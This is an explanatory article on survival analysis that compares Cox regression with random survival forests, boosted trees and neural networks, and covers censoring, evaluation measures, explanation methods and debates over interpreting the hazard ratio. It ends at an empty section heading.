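# Interpreting machine-learning survival models: statistical inference and visual explanation

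## Background: survival data, the Cox model and machine-learning alternatives

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as death, the relapse of a cancer or the failure of a machine. A survival model uses a person's predictors (input variables such as age or tumour size) to estimate how long that person is likely to stay free of the event. The standard model in medicine is the regression that the statistician David Cox published in 1972, which gives one number per predictor, with a standard error and a test. Machine-learning models for the same task include random survival forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Depending on the type, they can capture curved effects, interactions between predictors and effects that change over time, without an analyst specifying these beforehand. People call them black-box models because nobody can read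 the effect of a predictor off their parameters. Researchers have developed plots and scores to explain such models, and judging those explanations takes some knowledge of the data, the models and their outputs.

### Survival data and censoring

Take four invented patients whose follow-up starts on the day of breast cancer surgery.

| Patient | Age | Tumour size (mm) | Months of follow-up | How follow-up ended |
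|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 42 | 10 | Relapse |
| B | 54 | 35 | 24 | Relapse |
| C | 66 | 18 | 15 | Moved away, free of relapse |
| D | 49 | 15 | 36 | Study closed, free of relapse |

The time to relapse is known for A and B. If C and D relapse at all, C does so after month 15 and D after month 36. Statisticians call C and D right-censored, because their true times lie to the right of the last observation on the time axis. Each patient's data therefore consist of a time and a flag for whether that time ends in an event or in censoring. Chen (2024) stresses in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* that "time 0" has to mean the same thing for everyone, which here is the operation.

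In many survival studies, most participants are censored. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 23-year prostate cancer study in which roughly 68 to 80% of the men did not die of the disease and so count as censored.

The usual way to include patients like C and D, who had no observed relapse, is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It takes the event times in order, calculates the share of patients still under observation who got past each one, and multiplies these shares together. At month 10, three of four patients get past, a share of 0.75. C then leaves the group at risk without lowering the curve. At month 24, one of the remaining two gets past, so the estimated chance of staying relapse-free for two years is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Dropping C and D would give an estimate of zero, because the other two patients both relapsed within 24 months. Counting C and D as women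 who never relapse would give 50%, but this treats C as if she were still under observation at month 24.

This works only if the people who drop out resemble the people who stay. Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three situations. Under random censoring, dropping out is unrelated to the event, as when C left because she found a job in another city. Under independent censoring, the two may be related, but only through predictors in the data. For example, patients with high-grade tumours might drop out more often and also relapse sooner, while within each grade those who leave are like those who remain. Under dependent censoring, something unrecorded affects both, as it would if C had moved in with her family because she already felt ill. The analyst generally cannot tell from the observed data which situation holds, and has to argue for one from knowledge of the study. Most of the models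 and measures described below require random or independent censoring.

The assumption can fail more for some groups than for others. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, cite research in which marginalised groups were censored more heavily, which can make their predicted survival too optimistic. Competing events, such as death from a heart attack before any relapse, cause a related problem. Da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, note that treating such deaths as ordinary censoring inflates the estimated risk of the event of interest.

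### Survival function, hazard and cumulative hazard

Three functions describe the same distribution of event times. Write T for the time to the event and x for a person's predictor values. The survival function is the probability of still being free of the event after time t:

S(t|x) = P(T > t | x)

It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard h(t|x) is the instantaneous rate of the event at time t among people still free of it. It is a rate per month or per year and not a probability, so it can exceed 1, and it can rise and fall over time. The cumulative hazard Λ(t|x) adds up the hazard from time 0 to t, that is, Λ(t|x) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u|x) du. One formula links them:

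S(t|x) = exp(−Λ(t|x))

The hazard is the rate at which the survival function S falls, divided by S, so it equals the slope of −ln S. Adding up that slope from time 0, where S is 1, gives the cumulative hazard Λ = −ln S, or equivalently S = exp(−Λ). With a constant hazard of 0.02 per month, for instance, the cumulative hazard after 36 months is 0.72 and the survival probability is exp(−0.72), or about 0.49.

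The Nelson–Aalen estimate of the cumulative hazard is the sum, over event times, of the number of events divided by the number of people at risk. For the four patients, it is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75 at month 24, which gives a survival probability of exp(−0.75) = 0.47, compared with 0.375 from Kaplan–Meier. The two estimates differ this much because there are only four patients, and they nearly coincide when many people are at risk at each event time.

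### The Cox model

Kaplan–Meier describes a group. To let survival depend on predictors, the Cox model writes the hazard as a product:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(b·x)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that everyone shares, and b·x is the weighted sum b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … of the predictors. Dividing one person's hazard by another's cancels h₀(t), so the ratio does not change over time. This is called the proportional hazards assumption. If two people differ by one unit in a single predictor xⱼ, the ratio of their hazards, known as the hazard ratio, is exp(bⱼ) at both month 1 and month 60.

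Since the cumulative hazard is multiplied by the same factor, the model also has a survival form, S(t|x) = S₀(t)^exp(b·x), where S₀ is the baseline survival function. A hazard ratio of 2 therefore squares the survival probability. With the constant hazard from before, survival drops from 0.79 to 0.62 at 12 months, a gap of 17 percentage points, and from 0.49 to 0.24 at 36 months, a gap of 25. Readers of survival plots easily miss that the difference in survival changes over time even when the hazard ratio is constant.

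Much of the Cox model's popularity comes from how it is fitted. At each event, the fit compares the patient who had the event with everyone still at risk. When A relapses at month 10, it divides exp(b·x) for A by the sum of exp(b·x) over A, B, C and D. When B relapses at month 24, it divides the value for B by the sum for B and D. The fit picks the weights b that maximize the product of these fractions, called the partial likelihood. C is in the first denominator but not the second, so the fit uses exactly what is known about her. The baseline hazard and the exact times drop out, and only the order of events matters. The model's standard errors and tests come from the same likelihood.

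The Cox model assumes that the log of the hazard is a linear function of each predictor and that no effect changes with time. An analyst can relax both assumptions by adding transformed predictors, products of predictors or terms involving time, but must first identify which terms are needed. Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues (2008) complained in *Random survival forests* that analysts then have to search for interactions by brute force or rely on subjective knowledge of where to look.

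### Random survival forests

A survival forest is a machine-learning alternative to the Cox model that averages the predictions of many survival trees. Each tree sorts patients into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits on predictors, such as whether a tumour is larger than 30 mm, until the patients within each group have similar survival.

The algorithm first draws a bootstrap sample for each tree by sampling patients at random with replacement. On average, a bootstrap sample leaves out 37% of the patients, who are called out-of-bag. Each tree starts with its whole sample in one node. At every node, the algorithm picks a few predictors at random as candidates, tries the possible cut points on each, and keeps the split that gives the largest difference in survival between the two resulting groups. Picking the candidates at random makes the trees differ from one another, which makes averaging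 them more effective.

The usual measure of a split is the log-rank statistic, which doctors know as the test that compares two Kaplan–Meier curves in a trial. *Efficient Log-Rank Updates for Random Survival Forests* (Sverdrup, Yang and LeBlanc, 2025) defines it as observed minus expected events in the left-hand group, summed over event times and divided by the standard deviation of that sum. Suppose the node holds the four patients above. Splitting at a tumour size of 30 mm puts A and B on the left. At month 10, half of the patients at risk are on the left, so the expected number of events there is 0.5 and the actual number is 1. At month 24, only B and D are still at risk, and the difference is again 0.5. The sum is 1.0, its standard deviation is 0.71, and the statistic is 1.41. Splitting at age 60 puts A and C on the left instead. Month 10 again contributes 0.5, but month 24 contributes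 nothing because nobody on the left is still at risk. The statistic is 0.5/0.5 = 1.0, so tumour size separates these patients better than age.

In practice, a further rule would block that split. Each end node must contain some minimum number of distinct event times, and neither C nor D relapsed. The rule is needed because, once no permitted split remains, the algorithm computes a Nelson–Aalen estimate of the cumulative hazard in each end node, and this estimate would be zero at all times in a node without events.

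To predict for a new patient, the forest runs her predictor values through every tree and takes the cumulative hazard curve stored in the end node she reaches. The forest's prediction is the average of these curves over all trees, which the formula S = exp(−Λ) converts into a survival function. Software varies on this last step. The Python library scikit-survival estimates both a Kaplan–Meier and a Nelson–Aalen curve in each end node, according to its documentation page *random survival forest*, and averaging survival curves gives a slightly different answer from averaging cumulative hazards and converting afterwards. For a patient in the original data, an out-of-bag prediction averages only the trees whose samples left her out. Those trees never used her outcome, so out-of-bag predictions can be used to check how well the forest would predict for new patients.

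This procedure does not assume proportional hazards or linear effects, and it produces nothing like a coefficient. Chen observes that the forest grows greedily, one split at a time, and that it is hard to write down an overall objective that it optimises. The Cox model does have such an objective, which is used to calculate its standard errors.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but it builds them in sequence, fitting each new shallow tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The loss function determines what counts as an error. *SurvICL* (2026), a paper on a foundation model for survival data, compares versions of gradient boosting that use the Cox partial likelihood, a smoothed C-index (a ranking measure defined below) or, in SurvivalBoost, a score for the predicted probabilities.

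The choice affects interpretation. *Predicting MCI-to-Alzheimer’s Conversion* (Arias Santa, Daza-Santacoloma and Serna Serna, 2026) lists boosted trees among the methods that relax proportional hazards, but the version it describes uses the Cox loss and gives each patient a single score that does not depend on time. Converting that score to survival curves in the usual Cox way leaves the hazards proportional, because the boosted trees replace only the b·x in the Cox formula with something much more flexible.

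DeepSurv makes the same substitution, replacing b·x with a neural network. Other networks drop the Cox formula. DeepHit divides follow-up into intervals and outputs the probability that the event falls in each, from which the survival curve follows by subtraction. Nnet-survival outputs the hazard in each interval. Both allow curves of almost any shape but need enough events per interval to estimate them. Since 2025, researchers have also applied pretrained foundation models for tables to survival data, as in *SurvICL* and *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026). More flexible models do not necessarily predict better. In the Alzheimer's comparison by Arias Santa and colleagues, seven models from Cox to DeepHit had C-index values within 0.01 of each other.

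### Why a curve is harder to explain than a number

Most explanation methods were developed for models that return one number per case, such as a house price or the probability that an image shows a cat. A survival model returns a whole function of time for each patient, so which of two patients is at higher risk can depend on the year. Suppose one patient has a predicted survival of 0.95 at one year and 0.40 at five, and another has 0.80 and 0.60. The second is more likely to die within one year, but the first is more likely to die within five. The effect of a predictor can also change over time. For example, a toxic treatment may lower survival in the first months and raise it later.

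One option is to explain the survival probability at a single time, say five years, as if it were an ordinary prediction. Another is to summarize the whole curve as one number. The median survival time is where the curve crosses 0.5, which may not happen within the follow-up period. The restricted mean survival time is the area under the curve up to a chosen horizon, which equals the average event-free time within that horizon. Ishwaran and colleagues proposed ensemble mortality, which sums a patient's cumulative hazard over the observed times of everyone in the data. It estimates how many deaths the data would contain if everyone had that patient's risk. Standard methods can explain any of these numbers, but none shows whether survival curves cross. A third option is to compute the explanation separately at many time points. This preserves effects that change sign over time, but the plots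 need an extra dimension.

Readers of an explanation also have to check which function it explains, because an effect that is constant on the hazard scale is not constant on the survival scale. As noted above, a hazard ratio of 2 squares the survival probabilities.

### Measuring the quality of predictions

Explaining a model that predicts poorly is of little use, so explanations usually come with a measure of prediction quality. The most common is the C-index, or concordance index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk. A pair is comparable if the shorter of the two follow-up times ends in an event. Among the four patients above, A can be compared with each of the others because A relapsed first, and B can be compared with D. C cannot be compared with B or D because C might have relapsed before or after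 them.

Suppose a model predicts that the probability of being relapse-free at month 20 is 0.30 for A, 0.60 for C, 0.70 for D and 0.80 for B. It ranks A correctly against the other three but wrongly puts B at lower risk than D. It therefore ranks three of the four comparable pairs correctly, so its C-index is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Harrell's concordance index, the most common version, can be biased because it counts only the pairs of subjects that censoring leaves comparable. Uno's version reweights the pairs to correct for this. Antolini's compares the two subjects' predicted survival probabilities at the time of the earlier event, which suits models whose survival curves cross. da Silva and Alvares cite work in which switching between versions changed which model looked best.

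The Brier score measures the error in predicted survival probabilities at a chosen time. It is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted probability and their actual status, which is 1 if they are still free of the event and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and with no censoring, a model that predicts 0.5 for every patient scores 0.25.

The Brier score must also account for censoring. C was censored at month 15, so C's status at month 20 is unknown and C contributes no squared error. To compensate, patients who remained under observation get more weight. C was one of three patients still in the study at month 15, which puts the chance of remaining under observation at 2/3. B and D therefore each get a weight of 1.5, while A, who relapsed before any censoring, keeps a weight of 1. The Brier score at month 20 is (0.30² + 1.5 × 0.20² + 1.5 × 0.30²)/4, or about 0.07. Averaging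 the score over a range of times gives the integrated Brier score. These weights assume that censoring does not depend on the predictors. If it does, the weights must depend on them too.

Halving every predicted probability does not change the order of the patients, so the C-index stays at 0.75, but the Brier score rises to 0.30, which is worse than predicting 0.5 for everyone. Published models can have a much milder form of this problem. da Silva and Alvares rebuilt a model of hard-drive failure whose original paper reported a C-index of 0.958, and found that the observed risk of failure exceeded the average prediction by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.1 at 36 months. These gaps are small, but a C-index would not have revealed large ones either. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% relied on measures that did not fit their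 stated aim, often without stating or correcting for their assumptions about censoring. If clinicians will see a model's survival curves, its evaluation should include the Brier score or another check on the probabilities.

### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a population, for instance how predicted five-year survival changes on average as tumour size grows. A local explanation covers a single patient, for instance why her predicted survival curve lies below the average. Both can be correct even when they differ. If a drug raises predicted survival in half the patients and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes every patient's prediction.

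Some survival models can be interpreted directly. A reader can understand a Cox regression with a handful of predictors from its coefficients, and can follow the branches of a single small survival tree to an end node and look at the curve there. An average of 1,000 such trees can't be read this way, so the analyst has to compute an explanation after fitting, which the literature calls post-hoc. The distinction is not sharp, because a Cox model with curved terms and a dozen interactions is also hard to interpret from its coefficients. Langbein and colleagues recommend post-hoc methods for classical models too.

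Many post-hoc methods are model-agnostic. They need only a model's predictions for chosen predictor values, so the same plot can compare a forest with a Cox model. Other methods use the internals of one type of model, such as the splits of a tree or the gradients of a neural network. Both kinds describe the fitted model rather than the data-generating process, the real-world mechanism behind the data. For example, if the data lack tumour stage and one hospital treats most of the advanced cases, a forest may use hospital as a stand-in for stage. A correctly computed plot will then show a large effect of hospital, even if moving a patient to another hospital would not change their survival.

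## What a Cox model says about a predictor that a black box does not

### Inference on a predictor

Suppose a Cox model of relapse after breast cancer surgery includes age, tumour grade and tumour size in units of 10 mm. In this invented example, tumour size has a coefficient of 0.405 with a standard error of 0.15, so its hazard ratio is exp(0.405) = 1.50. Among patients of the same age and grade, those whose tumours are 10 mm larger relapse at 1.5 times the rate throughout follow-up.

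Inference on a predictor starts from a population quantity called the estimand. Here the estimand is the log hazard ratio per 10 mm between patients of equal age and grade, in the population that the sample represents. The coefficient of 0.405 is an estimate of it. The standard error describes how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new patients. It comes from the partial likelihood and is small if the fit gets much worse as the coefficient moves away from 0.405.

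The 95% interval is 0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or 0.111 to 0.699, which gives a hazard ratio between 1.12 and 2.01. If the model is right, about 95% of intervals constructed this way contain the true value. To test for no effect, we divide the estimate by its standard error, which gives 2.7. If tumour size had no effect, a value at least this far from zero would occur in about 0.7% of studies, so the p-value is 0.007.

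### Why a forest or neural network has no equivalent

A survival forest with 1,000 trees may split on tumour size several thousand times, at different cut points and among different subgroups of patients, so no single split gives the effect of tumour size. A single weight in a neural network doesn't give a predictor's effect either. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with data on Portuguese school students. A linear model predicts a student's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese, with a slope of 0.77 and a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.91. A three-layer network that uses all available predictors cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but a high value for one weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the other weights.

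An analyst can instead vary a predictor and record how the prediction changes, but the answer then differs between patients and over time. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with a treatment that at first protects them and later harms them. A random survival forest reproduced the reversal, but a standard Cox model missed it because it gives the treatment a single number, which cannot describe an effect that changes direction.

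Standard errors are a separate difficulty because the usual formula assumes that the analyst chose the form of the model before looking at the outcomes. A forest uses the outcomes to choose its splits, so the difference across a chosen split tends to look larger than it is. (An analyst who tries twenty Cox models and reports the best one has the same problem.) The structure of the model also varies from sample to sample, and studying one fitted model does not reveal this variation. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a decision tree that never splits on some predictor, although a tree grown on a slightly different sample would.

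Ignoring it can make an interval far too narrow. *A comparison of time to event analysis methods* (Aivaliotis, Palczewski and colleagues, 2021) fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest to data on 34,493 British women, of whom 1,571 developed breast cancer. For obese women compared with those of normal weight, the Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 1.16 (interval 0.94 to 1.42), and the forest gave an odds ratio of 1.36 for cancer within 15 years (interval 1.33 to 1.39). Odds ratios and hazard ratios are close when so few people have the event, so the two intervals can be compared, and the forest's is about nine times narrower on the log scale.

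Aivaliotis and colleagues calculated the forest's interval from the standard error of its average prediction. That error shrinks as more women are included, even if the forest is wrong about all of them. The forest's C-index was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Aivaliotis and colleagues advise caution with these intervals, but a reader who trusted them would think the forest had found an effect that the Cox model was too weak to detect. Valid intervals exist for some summaries of black-box models, but they have to account for how the model would change if it were trained on different data.

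### Three questions about a predictor

People who ask what effect a predictor has may be asking about the model, the population or the consequences of an intervention. For example, a dataset on patients with advanced cancer might include a pain score and whether each patient takes opioids. Sicker patients have more pain and so take more opioids. A forest fitted to these data might split on the pain score and never on opioid use.

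| Question | What an answer requires | Answer for opioids |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model use the predictor? | The fitted model | It doesn't. Changing "no" to "yes" leaves every prediction the same |
| How does the predictor relate to survival in the population? | Data from that population and a measure of uncertainty | Patients who take opioids die sooner |
| What would happen if someone changed the predictor? | An experiment, or assumptions about causes | Stopping opioids would not prolong life |

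All three answers are correct. The question about the population also needs to specify which patients are being compared. Opioid users die sooner than non-users overall, but there may be no difference among patients with the same pain score.

A coefficient in a Cox model is both a part of the model and an estimate of a population quantity, so users rarely have to separate the model from the population. In a randomised trial, people commonly also read the treatment coefficient as an estimate of the treatment's causal effect. With a black-box model, the step from the model to the population and the step from the population to the effect of an intervention each need their own justification.

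### When analysing a model can teach something about the world

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that researchers can draw conclusions about a population from a model, but that much work on explanation confuses this with what they call model audit. An auditor wants to know what the model does, perhaps to find errors or check that it meets legal standards, so even its output for an impossible patient can be informative. A scientist who wants to learn about the world should care only about the model's behaviour on realistic cases.

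Their argument starts from the best possible prediction rule, the one with the lowest expected error in the population. Statistical theory identifies this rule for each common measure of error. For squared error, it predicts the average outcome among people with the same predictor values. A well-trained model approximates this rule, so the model as a whole can represent something real even if none of its weights does.

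The same reasoning applies to survival models. The Brier score at five years is a squared error, so the true five-year survival probability S(5|x) minimises it in the population, provided that the censoring weights are correct. Training a model only to rank patients does not guarantee that it will recover this probability.

Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Write the scientific question as a quantity.
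2. Check that the best possible predictor could answer it, if necessary with added knowledge of how the predictors vary together.
3. Find a calculation that turns a model into an answer, and that gives nearly the right answer when the model is nearly the best one.
4. Carry out that calculation with the available data.
5. Measure the uncertainty.

In the school example, the aim is to estimate the expected mathematics grade of a student with a given Portuguese grade. The network also uses the student's other characteristics, so the calculation averages its predictions over students who actually have about that Portuguese grade. The resulting curve is fairly certain for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17, on a scale of 0 to 20. Outside that range, there are few students and the intervals are wide.

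The uncertainty comes from averaging over a limited number of students and from the difference between the fitted network and the best possible predictor. In this example, most of it came from that difference. The forest intervals in the breast cancer study accounted only for the uncertainty from averaging.

The interval for the model's own error is the weakest point, because it is valid only if the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its models, averaged over many training sets, would equal the best possible predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a strong, untestable assumption. It is also doubtful for most black-box models, which smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise. They add that conclusions from a poorly predicting model are unreliable, and that researchers should use a more reliable way to calculate the quantity if they have one.

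Even a perfect predictor describes only associations. Inferring the effect of an intervention from it requires further assumptions, for example that the data include everything that affects both opioid use and survival.

### Problems with the hazard ratio

The Cox model's advantage depends on the hazard ratio being worth estimating, and statisticians have criticised the hazard ratio for years. Most of the debate concerns treatments in randomised trials, where baseline differences between the groups cannot explain the problems, but the same problems affect other predictors.

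#### Effects that change over time

A constant hazard ratio is often unrealistic. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients on a waiting list for a kidney. Patients who received a transplant had 2.8 times the hazard of death of those still waiting in the first weeks, and 0.3 times the hazard after a year or more. A single ratio would hide both the danger of the operation and most of its benefit.

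#### Non-collapsibility

The hazard ratio can also change over time even when the treatment works equally well for everyone at all times. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes a hypothetical trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Treatment halves the hazard in both groups, from 0.5 to 0.25 for carriers and from 0.1 to 0.05 for the others. At the start, half the patients in each arm are carriers, so the average hazard is 0.30 in the control arm and 0.15 in the treatment arm, a ratio of 0.5.

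Carriers die sooner, but treatment slows their deaths. By time 5, carriers make up 27% of survivors in the treated arm and 12% in the control arm. The average hazard is about 0.104 in the treated arm and 0.148 in the control arm, a ratio of 0.70. The treatment seems to be losing its effect, although it still halves every patient's hazard. Later, when almost no carriers remain in either arm, the ratio returns to 0.5.

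Statisticians call a measure non-collapsible if the value for a whole population can differ from the value in its subgroups even when all the subgroups agree and nothing confounds the comparison. The path that the ratio takes depends on how the unmeasured risk, or frailty, varies between people. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda (2026), in *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates*, give the formula for a common choice, in which frailty multiplies each person's hazard and follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ:

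HR(t) = exp(b) × (1 + θA(t)) / (1 + θA(t) exp(b))

Here exp(b) is the hazard ratio between people of equal frailty, and A(t) is the cumulative hazard of an untreated person with average frailty. If exp(b) is 0.5 and θ is 1, the ratio starts at 0.5, reaches 0.67 when A(t) is 1, and keeps rising toward 1.

Adding a strong predictor to a Cox model usually moves the treatment coefficient away from zero, even in a perfectly randomised trial, so the change is not evidence of confounding. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, point out that adjusted hazard ratios from observational studies therefore cannot be compared with unadjusted ones from trials. Proportional hazards will also rarely hold exactly, because an effect that is constant given some predictor will generally not be constant once the analyst leaves that predictor out.

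A treatment can also have the same hazard ratio in two groups but benefit one more than the other. In another invented trial by Dumas and Stensrud, treatment halves the hazard for patients with other illnesses and for those without. Five-year survival improves by 14.9 percentage points for patients with other illnesses but by only 5.8 points for the rest.

#### Comparing different survivors

The most disputed criticism concerns cause and effect. The hazard at time 5 describes only people who have survived to time 5, and in the genetic example the survivors in one arm differ from those in the other. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this objection well known in 2010, and Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen developed it into an argument about what the ratio means in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios* (2018).

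The Cox coefficient b has a causal reading in a randomised trial with proportional hazards. If S₁(t) is the survival probability if everyone received the treatment and S₀(t) is the probability if nobody did, then exp(b) = ln S₁(t) / ln S₀(t) at every time t. Both probabilities refer to the whole population, so the comparison is fair, but few people can make sense of a ratio of log probabilities. The usual reading, as a ratio of hazards, is easier to grasp, but it compares people who would survive to time t if treated with people who would survive to time t if untreated. If the treatment works, the treated survivors include frail people who would have died without it.

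Martinussen and colleagues simulated 20,000 people with a treatment hazard ratio of 0.5 up to time 4 and 1 afterwards. The fitted ratios, 0.51 and 1.03, were close to these values. Among people of equal frailty, the ratio stayed between 0.33 and 0.80 throughout the eight time units they examined. The treatment therefore still lowered the hazard after time 4, although a reader would naturally conclude from the fitted ratios that it had stopped helping.

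One proposed remedy is to compare hazards only among people who would survive to time t with or without treatment. No study can identify these people without strong assumptions, because nobody is observed under both conditions. The resulting "causal hazard ratio" can also mislead. *Revisiting Hazard Ratios* (2025) gives an example where survival is better with treatment at every time after a certain point, yet the ratio is above 1.

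Ying and Xu (2023), in *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio*, reject the criticism that the hazard ratio is not causal. They cite the textbook by Hernán and James Robins, which defines a population causal effect as a contrast between features of the outcome distributions under different treatments, and counts hazards among those features. By that definition, even a hazard ratio that changes over time is causal. They also recommend looking at the ratio over the whole follow-up. If a treatment kills frail patients early and does nothing for the rest, the hazard ratio can fall below 1 later, but the treated survival curve never rises above the untreated one.

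Bartlett and colleagues also defend a causal interpretation at the population level, while warning that the survivors differ. They and the critics disagree largely about whether a causal effect has to compare the same people. Under either definition, the critics are right to warn readers of medical results that a hazard ratio drifting towards 1 does not show that a treatment has stopped working.

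How much this matters depends on the study. Hernán's main example was a trial of hormone therapy in which the yearly hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated trials with a true hazard ratio of 2 and an unmeasured risk factor in half the participants. When that factor raised the hazard fivefold, the estimated log hazard ratio was 18% too small, giving a hazard ratio of about 1.77. The estimate was half the true value only when the factor raised the hazard about fifteenfold. In scenarios where fewer than 15% of participants had the event, the yearly estimates were never more than 18% too small, even when the factor raised the hazard tenfold.

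The hormone trial had 335 events among roughly 16,000 women, so the loss of frail participants is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Chance could also explain it, because the interval for the late hazard ratio ran from 0.42 to 1.14. Abrahamowicz and colleagues also cite a review of 27 large trials that found no systematic weakening of hazard ratios. The loss of frail participants is therefore most serious when events are common and the data omit strong risk factors, as may happen in studies of advanced cancer.

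### What a misspecified Cox coefficient summarises

If the hazard ratio changes over time, no single coefficient describes it throughout follow-up, but the Cox estimate still approaches a definite value as the sample grows. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda explain that when the model's only predictor has two values, such as treatment or control, this value corresponds to a weighted average of the hazard ratio over follow-up. With more predictors, that interpretation does not hold in general.

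The weights depend on censoring. If a treatment's hazard ratio is 0.5 for four years and 1 afterwards, a study that ends after four years will estimate about 0.5, while one that continues to year eight will estimate something between 0.5 and 1. Neither estimate is wrong. When hazards are not proportional, a hazard ratio therefore means little without the length of follow-up and the pattern of censoring.

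In a misspecified Cox model, the test of no effect is more robust than the estimate of the effect. If a treatment does nothing, leaving out another predictor that is independent of it does not create a false effect. *Propensity weighting plus adjustment in proportional hazards model is not doubly robust* (2023) cites proofs that tests from misspecified models in randomised trials keep the correct rate of false positives, given certain conditions on censoring and a suitable variance formula. The usual likelihood-based intervals also need a correction, which *Likelihood confidence intervals for misspecified Cox models* (2025) derives. With these corrections, the coefficient from a misspecified model of a two-arm trial is still usable as a summary of the average relative rate of events over that study's follow-up, but not as the ratio for a particular patient or year.

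Researchers can avoid the dependence on censoring by deciding which population quantity to estimate before they choose a model. Dumas and Stensrud prefer differences in survival at a stated time, such as five years, which do not require proportional hazards and are collapsible. A forest predicts survival curves, so it can estimate such a difference, but it does not automatically provide a valid standard error.

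It is also possible to keep something close to the Cox coefficient. *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters* (2020) proposes choosing a quantity that equals the model's coefficient when the model is right and still has a clear meaning when it is wrong. *Efficient nonparametric estimators of discrimination measures with censored survival data* (2024) uses a survival version, which for a single predictor X is:

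β(t) = cov[ln(−ln S(t|X)), X] / var(X)

Under a Cox model, ln(−ln S(t|x)) equals ln Λ₀(t) + bx, where Λ₀ is the baseline cumulative hazard and b is the predictor's coefficient. The straight line that best fits ln(−ln S(t|x)) as the predictor varies across the population therefore has slope b at every time. If the Cox model is wrong, the slope may change with t, but it does not depend on who dropped out of the study. The slope is defined using only the true survival function, so an analyst can estimate the slope with a machine-learning model.

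## Deciding whether a black-box model is needed

An analyst who replaces a Cox model with a forest or a neural network loses easily interpreted effect estimates and their standard errors. The usual reason for switching is more accurate prediction, and the analyst can measure that gain before making the switch.

### How much accuracy flexible models add

For ordinary clinical predictors, the gain from a black-box model is usually small. In *A large-scale neutral comparison study of survival models on low-dimensional data*, Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2026) compared 21 models on 34 real datasets, each with at least 100 events and fewer predictors than people. They tuned each model twice, once for the C-index and once for the integrated Brier score. No model ranked significantly above a plain Cox model on either measure. Only two had a better average rank than the Cox model on the Brier score: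 CoxBoost, which builds a Cox model by boosting, and a forest whose splits use weighted combinations of predictors.

This doesn't prove that the models are equally good. With 34 datasets and about twenty comparisons, the test could miss modest advantages, and ranks don't show the size of a difference. The Cox model also rarely came first on a dataset, although with so many competitors, another model would often come out ahead by chance alone.

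Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl (2025), in *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, report the differences in C-index points for six clinical datasets. They used cross-validation, splitting the patients into five parts, fitting each model on four, testing it on the fifth, and rotating until every part had served as the test set. They repeated this ten times with new random splits.

| Event | Patients | Events | Predictors | Cox | Forest | DeepHit |
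|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes in older UK residents | 5,957 | 456 | 13 | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.747 |
| Death after a diabetic foot ulcer | 253 | 92 | 10 | 0.724 | 0.714 | 0.718 |
| Death after a heart attack | 500 | 215 | 16 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| Death of severely ill hospital patients (SUPPORT) | 8,873 | 6,036 | 14 | 0.571 | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Alzheimer's disease, with brain imaging | 285 | 34 | 55 | 0.712* | 0.773 | 0.726 |
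| Death with head and neck cancer, with imaging | 451 | 56 | 107 | 0.611* | 0.719 | 0.683 |

*Cox model with a lasso penalty, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Without the penalty, the values were 0.558 and 0.547.

A gain of 0.01 means the model ranks one more comparable pair in a hundred correctly. The forest gained nothing in the first three datasets, about four pairs in a hundred in SUPPORT, and eleven in the head and neck cancer data. The two imaging datasets have so few events that each test set contained only about 7 or 11. Repeating the random splits makes the average more stable, but it cannot show how much the gain would vary with new patients.

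The choice of predictors can matter more than the choice of model. Arias Santa and colleagues, whose seven models scored within 0.01 of each other, studied 661 patients from the same Alzheimer's project that supplied the 285 in the table. They condensed each patient's series of brain scans into 18 predictors, such as the rate at which the hippocampus shrinks. A Cox model scored 0.794 with six clinical predictors, 0.814 with the first scan added, and 0.863 with the scan history in place of that single scan. Careful preparation of the predictors may have provided the improvement that a forest otherwise would. The comparison is limited because the neural networks ran with default settings. The scan histories also extend up to each patient's diagnosis or last visit, so 0.863 does not measure how well anyone could predict at a first appointment.

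The SUPPORT results are a reason for similar caution. *A scalable discrete-time survival model for neural networks*, the paper that introduced Nnet-survival, compared a Cox model with three neural networks on 9,105 SUPPORT patients. All four scored about 0.73, although several predictors violated proportional hazards. These scores are far above every SUPPORT value in the table, probably because the two analyses used different predictors.

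### When flexible models win

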